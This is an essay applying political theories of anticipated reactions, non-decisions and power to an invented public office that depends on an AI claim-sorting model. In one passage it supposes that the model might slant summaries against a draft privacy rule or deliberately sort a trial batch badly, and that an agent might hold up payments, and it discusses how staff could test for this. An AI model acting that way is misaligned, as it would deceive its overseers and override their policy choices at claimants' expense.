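# Anticipated Reactions and AI: Influence Without Threat or Intent

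## Friedrich's rule and what it means to rely on an AI system

The rule of anticipated reactions is a proposition in political science about influence that leaves little trace. People often decide what to do by considering how someone else will react. That other party then shapes the outcome without giving an order or making a threat, and sometimes without knowing there was anything to decide. Carl Friedrich set out the rule in his textbook *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). He had ministers, parliaments and voters in mind, but the same pattern may arise where public bodies and firms rely on artificial intelligence. An institution may adjust its policies, records and routines in advance so that a model it depends on keeps working. Theories of power disagree on whether such adjustments give anyone or anything leverage.

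In an invented example, a public office uses an AI model to sort claims for disability and housing benefits. The model reads the forms, bank statements and doctors' letters in each claim, then sends the claim to payment, returns it for a missing document, or passes it to a caseworker. A private company, the provider, supplies and updates the model and can withdraw it. The office's privacy officer drafts a stricter rule requiring staff to remove medical details and the names of other household members before any software reads a file. Several managers suspect that the model would sort the edited files badly or stop working altogether. Nobody at the provider knows about the draft, and the model has produced no output about it. If the office quietly shelves the rule, has something influenced the office, and if so, what?

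### Crowe's single case

Friedrich thought that there was no adequate scientific answer to the question of what power is, so he listed some of its properties instead. He considered influence an elusive form of power because it mostly works by changing conduct while nothing appears to change. An official who drops a plan after imagining the row it would cause looks the same as one who never wanted it, so an observer sees only consent, even if the pressure was heavy.

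Friedrich's main illustration concerns Sir Eyre Crowe, a permanent official at the British Foreign Office. When asked privately how far public opinion affected foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one instance, a quarrel over Venezuela, in which the public had forced the Foreign Office to change course. His answer implied that public opinion hardly mattered. Friedrich replied that Crowe had forgotten the discussions officials had around him almost every day about how the public or Parliament would react to a particular step. Because officials foresaw trouble and avoided it, they seldom had to change course.

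Before the First World War, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, hesitated to say what Britain would do if war broke out in Europe. The French statesman Raymond Poincaré, among others, later called that hesitation a major cause of the war. Grey held back because he feared the Liberal public and believed the cabinet would have to resign if it declared itself ready to fight Germany on the side of France and Russia. Crowe thought the policy a terrible mistake. By the 1930s, Friedrich reports, considered opinion agreed with Crowe, but it also accepted Grey's belief that the cabinet would have had to resign. The example is persuasive, but it rests on a counterfactual, since no cabinet ever made the announcement.

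### A test based on reversals

Friedrich's rule is narrower than its reputation, since it applies only where an observer finds at least one case of somebody reversing an earlier decision. Friedrich wrote that the whole setting is then "likely to be permeated by the influence" of the person or group to whom the reversal can be traced. Crowe's one case is therefore strong evidence for the influence he was playing down. It shows that the public could make the Foreign Office retreat, and officials who had retreated once had good reason to anticipate the public's reaction the next time. Friedrich believed that nobody before him had stated the rule exactly, though he pointed to scattered remarks in work on the referendum and on the US Senate's role in confirming judges.

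Crowe gave no date for the Venezuelan quarrel, but it was probably the crisis of 1902, when Britain and Germany used force against Venezuela. Warren Kneer, in a dissertation on Foreign Office policy in Latin America, writes that the Foreign Office had until then vigorously defended British claimants and bondholders in the region. The British and American reaction to the coercion of Venezuela abruptly ended that policy, and for the rest of Theodore Roosevelt's presidency the Foreign Secretary, Lord Lansdowne, and then his successor, Grey, deferred to the United States. If this is the case Crowe had in mind, it fits the rule well, because one visible retreat was followed by years of deference. It also shows how hard it can be to trace such influence, since Kneer cites an American reaction as well as a British one, and the later deference was to the United States.

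Later political scientists usually use "anticipated reactions" to mean only the first half of Friedrich's idea, that people act on forecasts of what others will do. By that definition, every adjustment to an expected response counts, and an analyst can find influence almost anywhere. Friedrich also required a decision already made, a retreat from it, and someone to whom the retreat can be traced. However, officials who forecast reactions perfectly would never have to reverse a decision, so his test would miss the influence on them. A single reversal is also weak evidence for a claim about a whole setting, which may be why he wrote "likely" and called the rule a hypothesis.

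Suppose the benefits office once introduced a minor rule that hid claimants' postcodes, then withdrew it after two weeks because the model had started sending routine claims to the wrong queue. Under Friedrich's test, that episode would be a reason to look for other rules that staff had dropped before anyone wrote them down. Without an episode like this, the managers' caution about the new privacy rule shows only that they expect trouble.

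But Friedrich's wording requires an individual or a group to whom the withdrawal of the postcode rule could be traced, and an earlier passage in his chapter explains why. His first axiom is that power presupposes at least two human beings, and ordinarily a group with common aims. He argued that a house, a love affair or an idea is not power by itself, but becomes an instrument of power once somebody who seeks power finds people who value it enough to obey him in return. On this account, the sorting model is like the house. The provider, or a manager who controls access to the model, might use it to get something out of the office, but the model would have no influence of its own.

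Friedrich offered the axiom as common sense. He was arguing against Thomas Hobbes's definition of power as a present means to some future good, which he thought so broad that it included a dime, and he was not thinking about machines. The axiom defines what his rule covers, but it is not an argument against extending the rule to a system that can itself plan and respond.

### Power, influence and the matters nobody raises

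Friedrich treated influence as a kind of power. A quarter of a century later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) distinguished the two in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. They began with an armed sentry who orders a stranger to halt. If the stranger stops because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun makes no difference and the sentry exercises no power. If the stranger is a saboteur who rushes the gate and is killed, the sentry has used force, and his power has failed. The gun is an instrument, and whether it gives the sentry power depends on what the stranger values.

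Power in their sense requires a conflict of values, actual compliance, and a sanction, meaning a reward or penalty that one party can promise or threaten. The sanction works only on someone who understands what the other party wants, would feel the penalty as a loss, cares more about that loss than about what he would give up by complying, and believes the threat is serious. They illustrated how power differs from related concepts by imagining a town in the American South where different groups of white citizens decide, for different reasons, to obey a federal court's desegregation order.

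| Term | How A prevails over B | In the imagined town |
|---|---|---|
| Power | B complies for fear of a sanction | Officials fear a charge of contempt; businessmen fear a boycott and lost profits |
| Influence | B changes course although A makes no threat, open or tacit | People who reject the ruling follow the townspeople they most respect |
| Authority | B complies because the demand is reasonable by B's own values | Moderates accept the ruling, or at least the judicial process behind it |
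| Force | A acts in the face of B's refusal and leaves B no choice | The court jails a defiant official |
| Manipulation (a kind of force) | B goes along without recognising the demand or its source | Most residents conform with little idea that there is an issue |

The provider of the sorting model can cut the office off, which looks like a severe sanction, but in the example the provider has demanded nothing. On these definitions, shelving the privacy rule would therefore not be submission to power. It could be a response to influence, if the managers had the provider's likely displeasure in mind.

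The line is hard to draw in practice. Bachrach and Baratz count tacit threats as threats, and they describe a young man who obeys his rich uncle in everything, perhaps because he admires wealth and perhaps because he wants the inheritance. He may not know which it is. An office that has heard of other customers losing service after a dispute could be just as unsure of its own motives. Bachrach and Baratz answered the objection that their scheme requires mind-reading by saying that courts infer intent from behaviour and that a close observer of decisions can too. They conceded that this makes their scheme harder to apply than their rivals' schemes.

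Bachrach and Baratz use Friedrich's rule to warn against overestimating power. A president whose bills all pass has not shown power over Congress if he submits only bills that a majority will probably find palatable. Friedrich had used anticipation to show the influence of a public that seemed to do nothing. The two uses are compatible, because in both cases the party that anticipates the other's reaction is the one that gives way. Together they guard against seeing too little influence and seeing too much, and both mistakes are easy to make about an AI provider. If the benefits office accepts every update to the model, the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the office is afraid to refuse or the provider releases only updates that it expects public offices to accept.

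In a footnote they add a different trap, the "rule of misanticipated reactions". A person grudgingly does what he thinks another wants, then finds out that he misread the other's preferences or that no punishment was ever coming. The privacy rule could easily be such a case, since the model might have worked perfectly well with the shorter files. The office would then have dropped the rule because of a bad forecast, and nobody would discover the mistake unless someone ran the model on files of that kind.

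The choices discussed so far are ones that somebody at least considers. Bachrach and Baratz are better known for their writing on matters that never reach that stage. Dominant values, accepted rules of the game, existing power relations and the instruments of force can, singly or together, keep a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. The outcome is called a non-decision, and the suppressed grievance is called a latent issue. If the board of the benefits office debates the privacy rule and votes it down, that is still a decision. A non-decision occurs when claimants dislike having software read their medical letters, but nobody in the office ever drafts a rule because everyone takes it for granted that the model must have the whole file.

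Bachrach and Baratz took their example from Vidich and Bensman's study of a small town, which the study calls Springdale. The school administrators there had real complaints. They kept them to themselves because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town traditionally settled its business by unanimous vote, and that people without professional training held most of the leading posts. This is anticipation again, but without a reversal that would reveal it. Bachrach and Baratz allowed that the town's leaders might have sustained the arrangement indirectly and even unconsciously.

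Bachrach and Baratz granted that a non-decision is invisible, since it is an event that did not happen, but argued that an observer can still detect the grievance and the biases that suppress it. Matthew Crenson later tried to do this for air pollution in American cities. In the benefits office, an observer would first look for claimants or caseworkers who object to the present use of medical letters, because without an objection there is no latent issue to explain. The observer would then look for whatever discourages them from raising the objection.

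### What the office may be expecting

An office may yield to another party because it depends on that party. Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that A has power over B to the extent that B depends on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of the alternative. A can hold this power for years without using it, and it becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not give.

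Emerson's A and B are persons or groups, so in his terms the office depends on the provider. But the office's managers may have quite different things in mind when they worry about the privacy rule.

They may expect the model to fail or get worse. It has been sorting full files, and without the medical details it might put urgent cases at the back of the queue. The model would then "react" to the shortened files only in the sense that a bridge reacts to an overload, and engineers who post a weight limit are not deferring to the bridge. Staff may also fear how a person will react. A director who must answer for the backlog can be angry with whoever caused it, and if staff drop the rule to avoid that anger, Friedrich's rule applies to the director.

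Or they may expect the provider to raise its price, refuse to vouch for the model's accuracy on redacted files, stop supporting the office's version, or move the office to another model. People make a company's decisions, so Friedrich's rule fits here as he wrote it, and Bachrach and Baratz's terms apply. Whether the expected step is a sanction depends on its purpose. A company that retires an old version for all its customers on the same day is not punishing a benefits office for its privacy policy, even if the office relaxes that policy to avoid the disruption.

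The system could also conceivably respond in pursuit of a goal. Staff might fear that the model, having found the draft rule among the files, would slant its summaries against the rule or deliberately sort a trial batch badly so that the office would give up. Of the managers' possible worries, this one most resembles Crowe's colleagues wondering what Parliament would do, because the office would be forecasting a strategy. It is also the one that Friedrich's first axiom excludes, because the strategist would not be human.

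An outsider would see the same shelved rule whichever of these the managers expected, and two managers at the same meeting may have expected different things. But each expectation has to be checked against different evidence. A trial on redacted files would show whether sorting gets worse. The contract and a telephone call would largely establish what the provider intends. Deliberate resistance by the model is harder to establish, because a poor trial result could equally be plain failure. Staff would need to know whether the model sorts the same redacted files worse when it has information about the trial's purpose. In every case the managers may also be wrong, and the office may have given up the rule to avoid a reaction that was never going to happen.

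### Upkeep and leverage

People routinely adapt to the tools they use. Office workers remove staples before scanning documents, for example. If the benefits office adopts a single date format so that the model stops misreading birthdays, that is upkeep, a change that keeps the tool working and sacrifices nothing the office values for other reasons. Upkeep takes staff time and some money, but these are ordinary expenses of using a tool. It should not count as influence, because by that standard a scanner would have influence over every office that removes staples for it.

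Leverage is the value an institution gives up elsewhere because it expects that it would otherwise lose or disrupt a system it relies on. In the privacy example, the office wants its claimants to have more privacy and would adopt the rule if the model could work under it, but shelves the rule to keep the model. Emerson noticed the same trade in unequal relations between people, where the weaker party gets one thing it values at the expense of others when the stronger party uses its advantage. Emerson's stronger party makes a demand, but a sacrifice counts as leverage whether or not anyone asked for it.

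We can test for leverage by comparing the office with an imaginary twin whose model works equally well under the stricter rule. If the twin adopts the rule and the real office shelves it, there is leverage, and the office has given up the privacy that the rule would have given claimants. If the twin also shelves the rule, perhaps because its lawyers think it unworkable, there is no leverage, even if the managers often mention the model. How much an office will give up depends on its withdrawal cost, which is what it would lose by switching the model off and using its best fallback, such as clerks who sort by hand.

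Many adjustments are harder to classify. The office might adopt the rule but exempt doctors' letters, or delay it for two years until a better model arrives. It might lengthen the claim form so that each fact appears in a fixed box for the model. A manager would see the longer form as upkeep, but a disabled claimant would need another evening to fill it in. Whether this counts as leverage depends on whether the office values the claimant's time for its own sake, and an office that does not will register no loss. This is a real weakness in the measure, which records what the institution gives up by its own values and includes other people's losses only as far as the institution cares about them.

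This gets worse over time. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for a process in which the weaker party changes its values so that yielding hurts less, though the imbalance between the parties may remain the same. An office that has shelved one privacy rule after another may come to think that such rules matter little. Its measured sacrifice would then shrink towards zero, and its later adjustments would look like upkeep, even though it still depended on the model as heavily as before. To detect this change, an observer would need to know what the office cared about before it bought the model.

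We also can't tell from a sacrifice, even a large one, who, if anyone, holds the leverage. The provider may never hear of the draft rule, and might not have minded it. The office has then given up something it wanted, possibly without anyone on the other side gaining from it.

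## The case that silence can be power

The provider in the benefits example may never learn that the office shelved its privacy rule. Some theorists would still say the provider has power over the office, because they think a party can prevail without acting or making demands, and perhaps without noticing that it has prevailed. The best-known evidence for this view concerns air pollution in American steel towns.

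### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. Researchers usually studied city politics by looking at disputes and recording who won. That method couldn't help Crenson because the cities that most interested him had no disputes. In *Power*, the social theorist Steven Lukes (2005) describes the study at length as an example of how to investigate power that nobody sees in use.

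Crenson first showed that differences in pollution and population could not fully explain why some cities acted sooner than others. He then compared East Chicago and Gary, two neighbouring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clear its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

US Steel had built Gary, and the city owed its prosperity to the company, while East Chicago had several steel companies. According to Crenson, US Steel's reputation was enough to keep dirty air off Gary's agenda for years, because people anticipated how the company would react. The issue eventually emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to step in. Even then, the company influenced what went into the ordinance while taking almost no part in the discussions.

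One of Gary's campaigners remembered that company executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible, and then do nothing for or against a law. He said something might have come of it "if only there had been a fight." An open refusal would have given the campaigners a position to attack and might have shown the city how far US Steel was prepared to go.

Crenson compared Gary with East Chicago, whereas Friedrich would have looked for an occasion when the company forced Gary's officials to reverse a decision. East Chicago serves the same purpose as the benefits office's imaginary twin, since it shows what a similar city did when it depended less on one firm. Emerson's account of dependence predicts the difference, because a city with several steelmakers risks less by annoying one of them. However, Gary also had a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had none when it passed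 its ordinance, so the comparison cannot separate the company's effect from the party's.

### The comparison across 51 cities

Crenson tested his ideas further using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. He looked at how the pollution issue's success varied with industry's reputation for power, whether industry spoke about dirty air, and the strength of the local parties. The issue tended to do worse where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry said nothing about it.

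Strong parties usually held back the issue of air pollution. Crenson argued that this was because party machines look for specific benefits to hand out, whereas clean air benefits everyone a little and imposes heavy costs on a few firms. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because the party would try to use it to gain influence with industry. Gary had both a powerful company and a strong party. If the general pattern held there, the party was improving the issue's chances, and US Steel's reputation would have to account for more of the delay.

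Crenson also found that cities preoccupied with business and industrial development tended to ignore dirty air. In such a city, people could overlook pollution without considering what a steel company wanted.

If industry's power works through people's expectations, its reputation is the right thing to measure. But local leaders may have judged industry powerful because nobody challenged it, in which case the silence would have produced the reputation. The pattern across 51 cities fits either explanation, so Crenson's case for anticipation depends heavily on the thirteen-year gap between the two Indiana cities and on what people in Gary remembered.

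Residents may also have kept quiet for reasons unrelated to industry's reputation. Hunnicutt and Henderson (2023), in *Air Pollution's Impact on Political Participation in the U.S*, found that air pollution reduces political participation because it threatens people's health and makes collective action harder. That could help explain why both cities put up with the smoke for so long, but not why East Chicago acted first, since the two were equally polluted.

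### How silent was US Steel?

US Steel was not silent about water pollution. Edward Greer's *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* (1974) traces its dealings with three levels of government over the waste its Gary Works emptied into the Grand Calumet River. In 1965 a federal conference gave the company until the end of 1968 to take significant action. US Steel got a one-year extension and then another, and by December 1970 it was demanding more time. When Indiana's pollution board ordered it to stop discharging inadequately treated waste, it asked for a rehearing and then appealed. The court sent the case back because the board had made serious errors, including failing to take a transcript. Meanwhile, US Steel and other large polluters campaigned successfully for tax changes that shifted much of the cost of cleanup to the public.

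Inside City Hall, Greer found something closer to Crenson's picture. Water pollution had never been a public issue in Gary until Richard Hatcher ran for mayor in 1967 and promised a local ordinance. Hatcher won but did nothing to carry out the promise. At first he lacked a majority on the city council and did not control the board of health. His aides gave water a low priority, residents were not pressing for action, and officials knew little about the state of the river. Officials also had a "tacit fear" of a quarrel with US Steel, largely because they thought pressure over water might drive the company out of Gary. Hatcher still took no action after he gained a council majority, so a shortage of votes cannot be the whole explanation.

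Fear of the company cannot be the whole explanation either. The same administration made serious efforts to control US Steel's air pollution, and a court upheld a strong order from the city's air pollution board. Smoke did most of its harm close to the mill, whereas the river carried much of the waste towards Chicago's water supply. Gary's officials were more willing to confront the company over the pollution that harmed their own residents most.

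In June 1971 the city's health commissioner, Herschel Bornstein, arrived at the Gary Works with a search warrant and took samples from the river. Nobody in the city had done this before. The plant's superintendent angrily called it a "raid". The mayor did nothing to strengthen the commissioner's legal powers, and Bornstein later resigned, partly because he felt City Hall had not supported him.

Greer was writing about water in the 1960s and early 1970s, so his account does not refute Crenson's description of local air politics before 1962. But it suggests that US Steel kept quiet when it safely could, and used delay and litigation when a government with legal powers made a demand. Executives who always agree and never commit themselves are arguably using a tactic too. In Lukes's own summary of the Gary case, the company thwarted attempts to raise the issue for several years, which would be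 hard to do by inaction alone.

The fear that US Steel might leave had some basis. Greer notes that the cost of pollution controls was often a significant factor in decisions to phase out older steel mills. Time reported that in the 1970s US Steel shut an open-hearth mill in Gary, claiming it could not curb the fumes right away. The closure put 2,500 jobs at risk in a city where unemployment was already approaching 15 per cent.

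### Power without intention or action

The Springdale school administrators whom Bachrach and Baratz described also kept quiet without being told to. But they knew what they wanted, so a researcher could discover a hidden conflict by talking to them. According to Lukes, Bachrach and Baratz later held that an observer who can find no conflict, open or hidden, must treat the consensus as genuine. He objects that power may also prevent a conflict from arising by securing people's consent. A resident of Gary who had never put a wish for cleaner air into words could still have had an interest in not being poisoned.

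Lukes defines power as affecting someone in a way contrary to their interests. This definition doesn't require a threat, so it includes much that Bachrach and Baratz would call influence. It also changes the significance of anticipated reactions. In his study of New Haven, Robert Dahl had argued that voters indirectly influence their leaders, who have to think about the next election. Lukes replies that politicians may just as easily avoid proposals that an elite would find unacceptable. Anticipation can serve voters or a steel company, depending on whose reaction officials worry about.

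Lukes allows that groups and institutions can exercise power without realising it, provided they could have found out the consequences of their actions. This is broader than the everyday sense of "exercising power", which suggests an individual deliberately acting on others. In his example, a drug company that unknowingly sells a dangerous drug still exercises power over the public, because its scientists and managers could have discovered the danger. By contrast, he holds that cigarette companies did not exercise this kind of power before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful, because they could not have known.

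Inaction can also be an exercise of power, provided that the actor could have acted and an observer can say what would have happened if it had. US Steel could have come out for or against an air pollution ordinance, and either position would probably have made dirty air a public issue. Its failure to take a position could therefore have helped cause the public's silence, even though both are cases of inaction.

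Lukes argues that anyone who attributes silence to power must support a claim about what the weaker party would otherwise have thought or done, and identify how the stronger party's action or inaction prevented it. This counterfactual is easier to support in an open conflict, because each side has said what it wants. When people are silent, the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers can look at what people do when the usual pressures relax, or when they see a chance to escape a subordinate position. Lukes points to India's Untouchables, who at various times converted in large numbers to religions that proclaimed equality, as evidence that they had not freely accepted their place in the caste system. He concedes that such evidence is never conclusive, and critics such as Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger doubted that it could be good enough.

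He thinks Crenson's study meets both requirements. People would rather not be poisoned, and East Chicago shows that a similar population did act under different conditions. US Steel's reputation was the mechanism, and it worked through what people in Gary expected.

But Lukes assumes that cleaner air would not have meant unemployment, and the later history of Gary makes that assumption doubtful. Some residents may have understood the choice and preferred to keep their jobs. Their silence would then have been a bargain, and Crenson's evidence that a demand was suppressed would be weaker than it looks. Even if everyone knew what they were giving up, US Steel would still have had leverage if the city gave up clean air it valued because it expected to lose its main employer otherwise.

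Lukes also identifies a case that the comparison between the benefits office and its twin would miss. Suppose the managers fear that the stricter privacy rule will break the model, the director opposes any new rule that might delay payments, and either worry is enough to stop the proposal. The twin's model works equally well under the rule, but the twin would still shelve the proposal because of the director, so the comparison would show no leverage. In what Lukes calls the operative sense, two parties can each exercise power sufficient to produce a result even though neither makes a difference to it. An institution under several pressures at once could therefore be giving way to all of them, even though each appears to have no effect when tested separately.

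### What carries over to an AI system

Gary's officials and the managers of the benefits office both depend on something, foresee losing it, and drop a proposal before anyone on the other side has said anything. A reputation is enough to produce this behaviour. Managers can be as wary of a model with a reputation for breaking as Gary was of a company that might leave.

However, US Steel had an interest in the outcome as well as a reputation. Greer estimated that bringing the Gary Works' water pollution down to the legal limits might have cost several hundred million dollars. The company's executives could find out what the city was considering and decide to stay out of it. They could also fight an order in court, lobby for a tax break or close a mill.

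The sorting model has no executives and no evident interest in whether staff remove medical details from a file. It can only read claims and send them to one queue or another. An AI agent with access to the office's email and payment system could do more, such as objecting to the draft rule or holding up payments. But US Steel's capacity to fight mattered because the company had interests to defend. Whether any AI system has aims that could play the same role is a separate dispute.

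Lukes's limits on silent power also count against attributing power to the model. US Steel could have broken its silence, but a model that never received the draft rule had no opportunity to comment on it. The provider, however, could ask its customers whether they are dropping privacy rules to suit its product, and by the standard Lukes applies to the drug company, failing to ask would be no defence. On his account, the provider could therefore have power over the office if claimants' interests suffered and the office would otherwise have adopted the rule. His account gives no comparable reason to attribute power to the sorting model, although Lukes and the political theorist Clarissa Hayward have debated how far power requires a responsible agent.

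The office can also test its fear with a trial on redacted files, whereas Gary's campaigners could not make US Steel reveal what it would do. A wider study could follow Crenson's design and compare offices that depend on one provider with offices that have several.

### AI systems as centres of power

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that certain advanced AI systems have themselves become "de facto centers of power", and that policymakers should treat them as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The gorilla of their title sits in the corner while people debate AI policy and changes the conversation by its mere presence, much as US Steel did in Crenson's account.

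Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that the law came to treat corporations as actors because other people and institutions were already negotiating with them, regulating them and working within the limits they set. In their view, institutions now respond to some AI systems in a similar way, though they do not claim that any AI system is conscious or a person. By their test, an entity functions as an actor when others must plan around its operations, must treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They exclude markets, which coordinate many people's behaviour but have no identifiable unit that makes decisions.

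Several of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' examples involve anticipation. Job applicants tailor their résumés to get past automated screening, and people who publish online change their style to suit a recommendation algorithm, without anyone having to tell them to. The paper also describes how organisations come to depend on a system as staff learn to work with it and redesign procedures around its outputs, and as the organisation adds other tools that depend on it. Their account of dependence is the most persuasive part of the argument, because it explains why officials might give up a policy to protect a system even if the system has no goals.

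Their test is too broad, however, because a traffic light would pass it. Drivers have to plan around the light, treat a red signal as a decision that calls for a response, and cannot easily override it. Unlike a market, the light is also a distinct object with identifiable outputs. Yet most people would say that the power belongs to the authority that installed it. The test can identify where people have to adjust, but not who holds power over them.

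The article is largely conceptual and draws on other people's research. Its most detailed evidence comes from four failed systems, which Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use to show how fragile the legitimacy of AI systems is.

| System | What went wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's recruiting tool (2018) | It marked down résumés containing the word "women's" | Amazon scrapped it |
| A healthcare algorithm (2019) | It underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending as a measure of need | The algorithm required a fundamental redesign |
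| The UK's A-level grading algorithm (2020) | It downgraded students from disadvantaged schools | The government abandoned it and went back to teachers' assessments |
| The UK's welfare fraud system (2024) | It wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate claims | The government paused parts of it but kept the underlying logic |

Two of these systems disappeared once people objected to them or found the fault, which fits poorly with a theory about systems that others cannot easily override. That alone does not prove that they had no power, since Gary also eventually passed an ordinance. But US Steel contested the orders against it, and there is no sign that either system resisted. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call AI's legitimacy "entirely derivative", because it comes from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on the systems. The welfare case supports their theory better.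 Frontline staff relied on outputs that they could not explain, and claimants had no meaningful way to contest a decision. Much of the system also survived the criticism, but it was the government that chose to keep it.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite Lukes when they describe AI systems as wielding power in their own right, but their cases lack the counterfactual he asks for. Amazon's tool had learned from the company's earlier hiring, so human recruiters might have turned down many of the same women. To measure what the tool changed, a researcher would need to know how similar applicants fared without it.

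The opacity of AI systems does not clearly support their argument, although it sounds odd to say that a company is exercising power through its model when nobody there knows what the model rewards. Amazon discovered the fault in its tool, so its earlier ignorance was probably the kind a company can remedy. Where nobody could have discovered an effect in advance, Lukes would say that the company was not exercising power, but his account gives no reason to attribute that power to the model instead.

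## The case that it is luck, or cannot be shown

Anyone who claims that a provider kept a privacy rule off an office's agenda has to explain why something did not happen. In the 1960s and 1970s, several political scientists doubted that researchers could explain such non-events without just finding what they were looking for. The political theorist Keith Dowding later argued that people who regularly get what they want without acting may be lucky rather than powerful. If he is right, offices could adapt their policies to a provider's product for years without the provider having any power over them.

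### Choosing among things that did not happen

Nelson Polsby wrote in 1963 that for every event there is an infinity of alternatives that did not occur. A researcher who studies non-events therefore has to choose which ones matter. In a passage Lukes quotes, Polsby accepted choosing outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted but did not get. But he thought that if people pursued those goals openly, ordinary research on decisions had a reasonable chance of finding them anyway. He objected to outside observers choosing a non-event that the community did not care about.

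The privacy rule is one of many things the benefits office has not adopted or done. It also has not hired more clerks, published its error rates or let the model approve claims without a human check. A privacy campaigner would pick out the missing rule and blame the provider, while an enthusiast for automation would pick out the failure to let the model approve claims alone and blame the caseworkers' union. Each could tell a plausible story about managers who foresaw trouble and kept quiet. Raymond Wolfinger made this complaint in 1971, when he wrote that the infinite variety of possible non-decisions lets the idea suit various ideologies.

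Wolfinger also argued that researchers could not avoid the problem by starting from a theory of how people would behave if left to themselves. When people behave differently than the theory predicts, either power has interfered or the theory is wrong, and the researcher cannot tell which. Suppose a researcher expects an office with a strong privacy policy to remove medical details from claimants' files, and it doesn't. The managers may be afraid of losing the model, but they may also never have cared about privacy as much as the policy suggests.

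Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, conceded that the term "non-decision" draws attention to matters that researchers may neglect, but he thought they could already investigate these by studying decisions. He also accused Bachrach and Baratz of confusing covert control with what E. E. Schattschneider called the mobilisation of bias. Schattschneider meant that any political organisation takes up some conflicts and suppresses others, so that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." Such a bias does not require anyone to choose what to suppress, as covert control does, and Debnam pointed out that it may even work against the people who make the decisions.

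In the benefits office, a deputy director who championed the model might quietly remove the privacy rule from every meeting's agenda. Or the office might judge all proposals by how many claims it clears per day, so that the rule looks like a drawback before anyone considers its benefits. That measure could also defeat the deputy director's own plan for a slower, more careful review of refused claims. In both cases the minutes contain no discussion of privacy, but someone controls the agenda only in the first.

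Debnam made a related complaint about Crenson's comparison of 51 cities. He admired its ingenuity but thought it reduced the cities to "little more than statistical artifacts". In his view, a city's inaction concerns power if a researcher can show it was intentional, which a correlation between industry's reputation and public silence cannot do.

### What an observer can still find

Bachrach and Baratz (1975), in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, replied that Debnam had contradicted himself. He held that researchers could observe acts of suppression by studying decisions, but also called these acts non-events, which nobody can observe. Debnam could probably answer this by separating the act from its result. When the deputy director strikes an item from the agenda, there may be emails and witnesses, but the debate that would have followed leaves no trace.

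But this answer would bring him close to Bachrach and Baratz's search for suppressed grievances. Polsby is fairly close to them too, since he accepted outcomes that people wanted and did not get. They differ over wishes that people hold but do not openly pursue. A researcher can discover many of those by asking in confidence. If claimants privately object to software reading their medical letters, and nobody minds that the error rates are unpublished, the researcher has a reason to study one non-event and ignore the other. By the same standard, a privacy campaigner would have to take the automation enthusiast seriously if staff privately wanted the model to approve claims by itself.

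This method fails where nobody has a grievance, even in private. Bachrach and Baratz admitted in their reply that their idea of interests was probably too narrow to analyse such a consensus. They wrote that perhaps, as Crenson and Lukes had suggested, their error had been to rely on people's own view of their interests.

Lukes replies to Polsby and Wolfinger that being unable to show power at work in a situation does not prove it is absent. He is right, but this is little help in showing that an office is giving way to a provider, because the lack of evidence is equally compatible with the office deciding for itself.

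Wolfinger's dilemma is hardest to escape when a researcher has seen only one office at one time. If the office later acquires a second model that handles redacted files well, and adopts the privacy rule within weeks, it is hard to believe that the managers never cared about privacy. If the office still doesn't adopt the rule, the researcher's theory was probably wrong.

Debnam's distinction still holds despite these replies. Good evidence that relying on a model keeps a question off the agenda would not show that anyone arranged it, and a provider can profit from a bias it did nothing to create.

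### Getting what you want without trying

The political philosopher Brian Barry's 1980 article *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* offers a way to describe such a provider. As Lukes and Haglund explain in *Power and Luck* (2005), Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is how much trying raises that probability, so luck plus decisiveness equals the chance of success for someone who tries. Power depends on how decisive an actor remains when others oppose what it wants. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier, but that does not make it more powerful.

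Suppose 100 benefits offices consider the privacy rule, and their provider would like them to shelve it. The invented figures below show how many offices shelve it.

| What the offices want | The provider stays silent | A strong provider objects | A weak provider objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few care about redaction | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Most want redaction | 10 | 70 | 12 |

As long as few offices want redaction, nobody can tell the two providers apart. Each has luck of 80 per cent and adds 10 percentage points by objecting. Once most offices want redaction, the strong provider's objection stops another 60 of them, while the weak provider's stops only two. The strong provider has more power throughout, even in years when it has no need to use it.

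Anticipated reactions can change these figures. If 50 more offices that want redaction shelve the rule because they expect the strong provider to object, the provider gets what it wants from them without trying. By Barry's definitions, its luck then rises from 10 to 60 per cent and its decisiveness falls from 60 points to 10. It seems perverse to call a provider luckier and less decisive because everyone knows how formidable it is. Barry's definition of power handles the case better, since power is an ability to overcome resistance whether or not anyone resists.

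Dowding built on Barry's distinction. He defined an actor's power as the probability of getting what it wants by acting, across all the situations that differ from the real one only in what other people prefer. Power in this sense stays the same when other people change their minds, but luck can disappear. Systematic luck is Dowding's term for regularly getting what one wants, without trying, because of how society is arranged.

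Dowding told Boag in an interview for the magazine *New Philosopher* that the idea came partly from studying British farmers after the Second World War. Farmers made up about 2 per cent of voters and did not live mainly in marginal constituencies, yet both Labour and Conservative governments often did what farmers wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important, so governments had their own reasons for helping. Dowding concluded that the farmers were lucky to share the government's interests.

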